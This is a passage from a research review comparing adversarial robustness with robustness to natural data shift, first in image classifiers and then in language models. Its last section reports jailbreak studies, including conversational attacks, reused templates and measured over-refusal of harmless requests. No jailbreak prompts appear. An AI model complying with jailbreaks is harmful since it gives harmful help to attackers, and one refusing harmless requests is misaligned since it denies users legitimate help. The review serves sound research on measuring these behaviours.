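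Robustness to shifted data doesn't protect against attacks either. CARD-Deck, then the top-ranked method for corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, had 83.5% accuracy on the shifted data, compared with 64.6% for a standard adversarially trained network. When unshifted pictures were attacked, CARD-Deck's accuracy was 1.0% and the adversarially trained network's was 49.4%.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

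Most of the adversarially trained models above learned from ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so their poor results on natural shifts might come from narrow data. Adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much compute as standard training, so earlier defences for CLIP relied on briefly fine-tuning the finished model on attacked ImageNet images.

Wang and colleagues show that one such defence, TeCoA, raised CLIP's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures from 75.5% to 80.1% but lowered it on ObjectNet from 68.9% to 47.6%. PMG-AFT had a similar effect on CLIP. Some of the drop on ObjectNet may come from the extra training on ImageNet rather than from the attacks used in it.

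ΔCLIP was instead trained on attacked pictures from the start, using about a billion captioned web images. The attacks in this table change each colour value by up to 4/255. The last column gives accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy without attack.

| Test | CLIP, unattacked | ΔCLIP, unattacked | ΔCLIP, attacked | Share kept by ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% | 80% |
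| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 74% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 68% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 47% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 91.3% | 81.5% | 89% |
| Sketches | 61.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 84% |

Ordinary CLIP again has one kind of robustness without the other, with 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet-A and none under attack.

ΔCLIP is usefully robust to both natural shifts and attacks, unlike the earlier defended models in this comparison. Its strengths are again renditions and sketches, where it beats ordinary CLIP on unattacked images and keeps most of its accuracy under attack. It trails ordinary CLIP on ObjectNet, and by a wide margin on ImageNet-A.

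Adversarial training may not explain those two gaps, because ΔCLIP is also a larger model with different training data. Another ordinary CLIP model, trained on 400 million LAION images, scored 59.9% on ObjectNet and 46.5% on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP does slightly better than that model on ObjectNet and about equally well on ImageNet-A. Measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy at this scale would require comparing ΔCLIP with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same billion images.

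## Why can the two kinds of robustness go together or conflict?

Adversarial and natural robustness can go together when one weakness causes both kinds of failure, but they can conflict when the features that are hardest to attack are also the most likely to change in the world. Simple mathematical models cover both cases and together explain fairly well why the measured correlations between the two kinds of robustness are so weak.

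### From random noise to attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the best case for a common cause in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that we should expect adversarial examples from classifiers that sometimes fail on images with random noise.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture $x_0$ correctly, and we add independent random noise to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that the classifier's errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The distance $d$ from $x_0$ to that boundary is then the distance to the nearest error.

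Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part has spread $\sigma$ however many pixels the picture has, and the classifier fails whenever it exceeds $d$. If $\mu$ is the error rate on noisy copies of the picture, then

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point.

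Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, which is 38.8 when $n$ is 150,528. So a classifier that fails on only 1% of random changes of that length must also fail on some change about 167 times shorter. Spread evenly over the picture, that change would be about 0.15/255 per value, well under one step of brightness.

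Lowering the error rate in noise moves the boundary away very slowly. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the ℓ2 budget that Liu and colleagues used, the classifier could fail on only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Real networks fail far more often. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures until it classified 99.9% of them correctly, but it correctly classified only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

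The boundaries of a neural network aren't flat, so they checked the formula on real ones. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the half-space prediction. In one case, a classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. (An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the nearest error overall can be much closer than the formula suggests for one label.)

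Part of the argument holds whatever the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that no set of errors keeps the typical noisy picture further from an error than a half-space with the same error rate in noise. If a classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the original picture $x_0$ has an error nearby. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already linked error rates to the distance to the nearest error, but on a simple synthetic dataset.

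If the argument is right, training against attacks should help with noise, and training on noise should help against attacks. Both happened with the CIFAR-10 networks. Several published defences that later failed against attacks also did not improve robustness to noise, so a noise test could easily have exposed them. The exception was a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks better but was no more robust to noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary being far from flat.

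### Why the argument doesn't extend to new backgrounds

The half-space formula works because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. But a new background changes the image a lot in a few particular directions, and whether it causes an error depends on which features the classifier uses.

Suppose we reduce a photograph of a gull to two numbers, one for the beak and one for the background, where positive means "gull". Both are 0.23. One classifier uses the sign of the beak number, and another uses the sign of the background number. Each is 0.23 away from an error, so each fails on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, and an attacker must change the input by the same amount to fool either one. If we photograph the gull in front of trees instead, the background number becomes −0.23, and only the beak classifier is still right. We could not have predicted which classifier would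 fail from the noise test or the attack, because both classifiers had the same results.

The link can fail even for synthetic corruptions if they don't resemble noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network called Inception v3 with and without random noise, and tested both versions on corruptions at five strengths:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
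| Out-of-focus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had the same side effect. At the strongest contrast change, the adversarially trained network had 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

Small changes can cause failures even without an attacker. On pictures with the strongest noise, the noise-trained Inception v3 had 57% accuracy, but this fell to 10% when the same kind of pictures had gone through ordinary JPEG compression, which people can barely notice. The common cause is therefore plausible for some natural changes, but these are mostly changes to fine detail, which differ from a change of scene.

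### Features that predict well but break easily

The geometry explains how close errors are but not what the classifier is responding to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks exploit real patterns in the data that help with classification but break under tiny changes to the input.

They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

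$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the condition on the left and fails the one on the right.

For example, suppose a coarse feature averages +1 for one category and −1 for the other, with a spread of 1. A faint pattern averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a spread of 0.01. The coarse feature alone gives 84% accuracy and the faint pattern gives 97.7%, so ordinary training would rely mainly on the faint pattern. If an attacker can shift either by 0.04, accuracy falls to 83% with the coarse feature and to 2.3% with the faint pattern. The faint pattern is fragile because its signal is small compared with the change the attacker can make, even though it is large compared with the natural variation in the data.

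To show that such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They changed each photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a photograph might be labelled "cat" though a person would still plainly see a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

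| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most surprising because every dog there gets the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would give the wrong answer on every real dog. The network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on real photographs.

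In the opposite experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well, although it had never seen an attacked picture in training.

Fragile features probably aren't the whole explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use them from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

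Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In the toy models of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), more superposition generally made networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced it. The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training on a toy dataset with 70 non-robust features made the network drop exactly those 70, even when it had room for all of them.

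None of this tells us whether a fragile feature is also spurious. Whether a feature survives an attack and whether it survives a change of place are separate questions, and the gulls can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Still predicts "gull" in a new place | Stops predicting "gull" in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Survives a small attack | Shape of the beak | Sea in the background |
| Breaks under a small attack | Faint texture of gull feathers | Faint pattern left by the camera used at the coast |

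Adversarial training discourages a network from using the features in the bottom row, while natural robustness requires avoiding those in the right-hand column. Both kinds of robustness improve if the network stops using the camera pattern. But if it stops using the feather texture and relies more on the sea instead, it becomes more robust to attacks and less robust to natural shift.

### How adversarial training can favour spurious features

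Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) prove in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that this kind of substitution can happen. Their model predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of the features $X$, with weights $\theta$. The true value depends only on the core features and random noise with spread $\sigma_w$. The spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones.

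The attacker may change the features by a total distance of $\varepsilon$, which shifts the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. The size of the weights, $\|\theta\|_q$, depends on how we measure the attacker's changes:

- For an ℓ2 attack, it is the ℓ2 length of the list of weights.
- For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the weights' sizes.
- For an ℓ1 attack, whose budget limits the sum of all the changes, it is the largest weight.

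The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the truth, so an error of size $|e|$ grows to $|e| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. If all the quantities follow bell curves and $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread of the unattacked errors, the average of $|e|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, or about $0.80\,\sigma_\theta$. Squaring the attacked error and averaging gives

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_q^2$$

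which is the content of their Theorem 1. Ordinary training minimises only $\sigma_\theta^2$. Adversarial training also favours small weights, and a model can often make its weights smaller by spreading them over more features, including spurious ones.

Take one core feature with a variance of 1 and one spurious feature that is identical to it throughout the training data. Let $Y$ be the core feature plus noise with $\sigma_w = 0.1$, and let the attacker have an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature, while one with weights (½, ½) uses both equally. In training their predictions are identical, so $\sigma_\theta$ is 0.1 for both. But the length of the weights is 1 for the core-only model and 0.707 for the mixed one, so the losses under attack are

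$$0.01 + 0.080 + 0.250 = 0.340 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 + 0.056 + 0.125 = 0.191$$

Against the core-only model, the attacker spends the whole budget on one feature and shifts the prediction by 0.5. Against the mixed model, the attacker has to split the budget, which moves each feature by 0.354 and the prediction by only 0.354. (Shrinking the weights slightly lowers the losses to about 0.322 and 0.185, so the mixed model still wins.)

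Now suppose the distribution shifts so that the two features become independent, each still with a variance of 1. The core-only model still has an ordinary loss of 0.01. The mixed model leaves out half of the core feature and adds half of an irrelevant one, so its loss is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 0.01 = 0.51$. Training against attacks has made the loss after the shift 51 times as large, even with no attacker present.

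### Why the type of attack matters

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so spreading the weights gives no protection. The sum of the weights is 1 for both models, and so their losses are equal:

| Weights (core, spurious) | Loss under ℓ1 attack | Loss under ℓ2 attack | Loss under ℓ∞ attack | Ordinary loss after the features become independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
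| (1, 0) | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.01 |
| (½, ½) | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.340 | 0.51 |

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale, say always three times the core feature. A weight of ⅓ on it then gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The weights (0, ⅓) add up to only ⅓, and the loss under ℓ∞ attack falls from 0.340 to 0.064. The attacker can still move the feature by 0.5, but that is now small compared with the feature's usual range. If the features later become independent and keep their scales, the ordinary loss rises to 2.01.

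A background may be a large-scale feature of this kind, since it covers much of the picture and a small attack can't replace it. The core feature could be small, like a beak.

In simulations with more features, Moayeri and colleagues measured the share of the squared weights that fell on spurious features. Under ℓ1 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget until it matched the proportion of features that were spurious. With four core and six spurious features, for instance, it would level off at 60%.

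The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits an object and its background but not an object's colour. It also assumes unlimited training data. The theorem shows that the adversarial training objective can reward greater reliance on spurious features, but it doesn't imply that every adversarially trained network must rely on them more.

### Tests on twenty networks

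To see whether this happens in real classifiers, Moayeri and colleagues tested ten versions each of two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Half had trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each. The most direct tests swapped the backgrounds:

| Test | Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks that relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones | Same for ℓ∞ attacks |
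|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same category or of a random one. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random instead of from the same category, and the one trained against the largest ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9%. For Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds have a matching background, the researchers retrained only each network's last layer, then compared its performance on birds with matching and mismatching backgrounds.

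The split between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training is roughly what the theory predicts. A further test added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell. Training against ℓ2 attacks made the networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background on both datasets tested, one with ten categories and one with 1,000. Training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only on the dataset with ten. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds differ more among ten broad categories, so it takes a larger change to make one look like another. Such backgrounds would count as large-scale features in the theory.

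Their evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, but about the same share on corrupted pictures. However, less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller share on ObjectNet anyway, as VGG16 did in Liu and colleagues' results.

Lower accuracy could affect the background tests too. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% loss had 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.8% for the ordinary one, and a network that is bad at recognising objects might rely on backgrounds for that reason alone. A comparison with ordinary networks of equal accuracy would help settle this. The difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training is harder to attribute to accuracy, because the two groups had similar ImageNet accuracy at most of the matched budgets.

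They also ran the experiment in reverse, to see whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five categories were mostly redder and the other five mostly greener, then trained ordinary networks on them. Stronger links between tint and category led to higher accuracy under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same link. Accuracy rose by up to four times as much under attack as it did without attack. The tint added 0.25 to one colour value of every pixel, changing the picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 8. A typical attack is far too small to undo that, so the tint stayed very reliable under attack, even though it had nothing to do with the object itself.

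### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why some of the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks relied less on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions under which this can happen.

Their data have a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it in a share $\zeta$ (zeta) of the training examples. Each feature forms two bell-shaped clusters. A feature is more separable, and easier to learn, when its clusters are further apart relative to their spread.

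Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change whenever the model does. They therefore study a simpler procedure: train a classifier on clean data, attack the training data once, and train a new classifier on the attacked data. They then compare the two classifiers on data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half of the time. The results depend on the attack and on the data:

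- With moderate bias in the training data, small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy after the shift for a broad range of separabilities.
- With severe bias, ℓ∞ perturbations helped if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, and hurt if the spurious feature was more separable.
- Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget brought no consistent improvement.

A rough calculation shows where these conditions come from. Suppose that both features have a spread of 1, and that their clusters are centred at $\pm\mu_1$ for the core feature and $\pm\mu_2$ for the spurious one. The core feature's average signal is $\mu_1$. The spurious feature's average signal is only $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because it sometimes points the wrong way. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from both, which takes a larger share of whichever signal is weaker. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

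| $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\zeta$ | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost | Reliance on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 1.0% | 2.5% | Falls |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.3% | 1.1% | Falls |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 1.0% | 0.4% | Rises |

An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The spurious feature varies more within each category because it sometimes points to the wrong category, so a classifier gives it less weight relative to its signal than it gives the core feature. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious signal than of the core signal, and reliance on the spurious feature tends to rise.

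This fits the mixed results for ℓ∞-trained networks, but the experiments of Wang, Pan and Wang used linear classifiers and synthetic data with only two features. Ordinary adversarial training, with new attacks at each step, gave the same pattern on those data. The conditions would be hard to check for real photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a beak or a background is. At least one paper outside image recognition, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), reports a benefit.

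### One formula with different worst cases

It is tempting to treat attacks and natural shifts as one problem because the same formula can describe both. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the model that does best on the worst distribution in some set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

The kind of robustness the formula describes depends on which distributions $\mathcal{U}$ contains. It describes adversarial training if $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that one can make by moving each training picture by at most $\varepsilon$, and protection against a natural shift between hospitals if $\mathcal{U}$ contains mixtures of data from several hospitals in any proportions.

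The two models from the worked example show how much it matters. Each row of this table gives their worst loss over a different set:

| Set of distributions | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data under ℓ2 attacks of 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.191 |
| Features identical or independent, no attack | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Features identical or independent, under the same attacks | 0.340 | 1.038 |

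DRO selects the mixed model with the attack set and the core-only model with the natural set. It also selects the core-only model when both changes are allowed together, although that model's loss under attack is higher than a developer worried only about attackers would accept.

Could one simply make the set large enough to include everything? Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, show what this costs. They let $\mathcal{U}$ contain all distributions within a distance $r$ of the training data, where distance means the smallest average amount by which one must move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound on the extra loss in the new conditions has the form

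$$\text{extra loss} \le L\cdot(\text{distance from } \mathcal{U} \text{ to the new data}) + C(r) + \text{a remainder}$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves, and the remainder doesn't depend on $r$. A larger $r$ brings the set closer to the new data but raises the penalty $C(r)$, because the model has to guard against more possibilities.

The set would need a very large radius $r$ to cover a new background. If the background changes half of a photograph's 150,528 values by 0.3, the photograph moves an ℓ2 distance of about 82. If the new data are about that far from the training data, a set with a radius of 0.5 would cover less than 1% of the distance. A set with a radius of 82 would reach the new data, but pixel distance can't distinguish a harmless change of background from a change in the correct label. The larger set would therefore also include distributions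 in which images of gulls have become images of sparrows and kept their old labels, and no classifier can do well on those.

The worst distribution for one model may be less harmful to another. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) treats adversarial training as a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) problem and trains one network to produce attacks on another. Attacks learned against one ResNet lowered the accuracy of other ResNets by 39 to 56 points but transferred less well to networks with different designs. A natural shift doesn't adapt to a particular network.

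A better approach may be to keep the formula but replace the pixel budget with changes that occur in practice. Robey trains a separate model to add natural variation such as snow to a picture, then searches for the version that is hardest for the classifier and trains the classifier on it. On photographs of street signs, classifiers trained this way handled the variation better than the baselines. But the method needs example pictures to learn the variation from, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that for most common corruptions nobody has a proper mathematical description of the plausible changes. Li, Mao and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the coming shift.

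## Do language models and game-playing agents show the same separation?

Language models and game-playing agents show the same separation to some extent. More capable language models do better on fixed collections of hard examples, but capability has been a poor predictor of whether a model resists jailbreaks. Go programs stronger than any human have also lost to opponents that learned to exploit them. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret than the evidence from image classifiers, because a language model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing too many requests or by failing to understand the attack.

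### A single score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. (The title is their word for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.) They gave 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics to 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier. They put the scores in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the tests, called $PC_1$, along which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is its weighted total:

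$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

If there were only two tests and they were positively correlated, both weights would be 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests would score 1.41, and a model above average on one and equally far below on the other would score 0. For the 26 chat models, the single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. Scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

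Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, where higher scores meant safer models. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
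|---|---|
| ANLI: reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the time | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: language questions edited to fool BERT and similar models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: language questions edited to fool newer models | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found by gradient search | −28.4% |
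| ImageNet-A (image models) | 97.9% |
| PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 (image models) | −41.8% |

Like ImageNet-A, ANLI seems to have become an ordinary test once models surpassed those it was built to fool. AdvGLUE shows this directly, since the same kinds of question without its edits had a 61.7% correlation with capability. The edits that once fooled BERT therefore hardly changed what the test measures. AdvGLUE++ may have a lower correlation because its edits targeted models more like the 26 in the study.

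### How much the negative correlations show

These results suggest that capability didn't help much against jailbreaks, but they are too weak to show that it makes models easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval for the −42.8% correlation runs from about −70% to just below zero, and the intervals for the other two jailbreak sets include zero. Eight of the 26 models also belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, so they aren't fully independent.

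The −41.8% for image models is hard to compare with the 97.9% for ImageNet-A because the two figures come from different sets of networks. Nearly all the networks in the PGD test were adversarially trained, and 14 were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the kind and size of attack used in training. Training against larger attacks usually raises attack resistance and lowers ordinary accuracy, so much of the negative correlation could come from differences in attack size.

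Ren and colleagues contrast static tests such as ANLI with dynamic attacks such as jailbreaks. However, their three jailbreak sets were also static in a sense, because they reused attacks developed against other models, whereas PGD searches for a new attack on each network. A model might resist a reused attack and still fail against one aimed at its own weaknesses.

How much does an attack lose when someone reuses it? Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this with 150 small models. They took 25 collections of training text, with three training runs on each that differed only in their random seed, and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and compared the models prompt by prompt:

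| What the two models share | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Training text and training run | 0.984 |
| Training text only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for two models from different runs in only 27% of pairs. But the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke the other about 93% as often. For models this similar, a fixed set of jailbreaks would miss each model's worst weakness but still give a fair idea of its overall resistance. Models from different companies probably differ more.

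The result also contrasts with *LLMs on the Line*, where the training text mattered much more than most other choices. In the jailbreak experiment, the training text accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model failed but had little effect on which prompts made it fail. An average over many prompts can hide that difference, which would benefit an attacker who can search for the best prompt.

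### Answering correctly and refusing

Another difference is that a model has to give the right answer to succeed on ANLI, but only has to avoid giving a harmful one to succeed on a jailbreak test. A program that printed random letters would therefore fail ANLI but resist every jailbreak.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) tested 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked directly and through 11 kinds of attack. It compared each model's failure rate with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. For direct questions the rank correlation was −0.71, so more capable models tended to comply less often. For two elaborate attacks, one of which builds up over a conversation, the correlations were +0.54 and +0.55, so more capable models tended to comply more often.

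The likely reason is that an elaborate attack only works on a model that can follow it. Suppose that an attack succeeds when the model understands what the prompt is asking for and then fails to refuse. With invented numbers:

| Model and prompt | Understands the prompt | Refuses if it understands | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, direct question | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Strong model, direct question | 100% | 85% | 15% |
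| Weak model, elaborate attack | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Strong model, elaborate attack | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

The strong model is much better at refusing in both cases, but it looks less safe than the weak model against the elaborate attack because the weak model can't follow it.

Something like this happened with two very small MobiLlama models. They complied with 53% and 64% of the direct questions, but the conversational attack succeeded only 1% and 9% of the time. Wang, He and colleagues also used another model to judge whether answers were relevant to the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed to resist complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, which supports this explanation.

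If much of the apparent safety of the least capable models comes from failing to understand the attacks, the relation between capability and safety could look different among models that all understand them. Ren and colleagues' 26 models included several very small ones, so the negative correlations they found may partly reflect this effect.

### The effect of refusal training

Developers also decide how strongly to train a model to refuse, and this can change its jailbreak score without changing its capability much. Refusal training is therefore a plausible confounder in the *Safetywashing* results. If the developers of some mid-sized models happened to train them to refuse more, capability and jailbreak resistance would seem uncorrelated or negatively correlated for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

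The small models offer some fairly direct evidence. A version of MiniCPM-2B with a further round of training on preferences between answers complied with 46% of direct harmful questions, compared with 19% for the version without it. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that such training can weaken refusals when it rewards helpfulness and contains few safety examples. Likewise, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning had an average failure rate of 28.9%, while two comparable models whose training data included reasoning about safety had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%.

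A model that refuses more attacks may just be refusing more requests of every kind. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in 134 models. It identified an underlying factor, which it calls refusal strictness, with HarmBench at one end and a test of needless refusals at the other. HarmBench supplied the harmful requests for all three of Ren and colleagues' jailbreak sets.

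Some defences have the same drawback. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) protected models by placing an example of a refusal before each prompt. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 73% to 41%. This loss roughly cancelled the gain in safety, though the change would have looked like a clear improvement if only jailbreaks had been measured.

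(An adversarially trained image classifier can't cheat in this way, because it has to return the correct label for every attacked picture.)

RuLES, a test in the *Safetywashing* appendix, partly avoids the problem. It gives a model simple rules to follow, such as keeping something secret, so scores depend less on training to refuse harmful requests. The correlation between scores and capability was 41.6% in straightforward cases, 23.5% when the user sent only unrelated, harmless messages, and 16.1% when the user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule. Most of the drop from 41.6% to 16.1% therefore occurred without any attack, so it is not clear evidence of the same separation.

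### Models from 2024 to 2026

Newer results show a slightly more positive relationship between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' capability on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their safety on 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreak templates. The rank correlation was +0.08 for 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 for an expanded set of 41 models, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60.

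The rise could be chance, because the interval for the difference between the two figures includes zero. Even a correlation of 0.34 would account for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings. Capability therefore probably has a weak positive relation to resisting these particular jailbreaks, compared with its strong relation to ANLI.

Which company made a model seems to matter more. Among the seven developers with at least three models in the comparison, Wang, Han and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak safety that remained after adjusting for capability. Safety scores among the more capable models ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. This is consistent with refusal training causing much of the difference, although developers differ in many other ways.

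These attacks were fixed and public. With just one of the three templates, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so that template could no longer distinguish between them. Published jailbreaks may be becoming outdated as tests, as ANLI did, perhaps because developers train against them. If so, the correlation with capability could keep rising on old jailbreaks without models becoming more resistant to new ones.

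### The missing comparison

All of these studies compare attack resistance with capability rather than with natural robustness. Capability is a reasonable substitute only if it predicts performance after a natural shift, as ordinary accuracy often does for image models. The image studies instead measured both kinds of robustness in the same models and corrected for ordinary accuracy.

A brief search found no study that does this for language models. The closest is Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tested three models on two collections of adversarially edited text and two sets of supposedly unfamiliar data, product reviews and medical diagnoses. They tested each model unmodified and with two methods for improving robustness, then correlated its results on the two kinds of test. The correlation was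 roughly zero for Llama2-7b, negative for Llama2-13b and positive for Mixtral.

Three models with three different results are weak evidence, especially without a control for capability. Wang, Han and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

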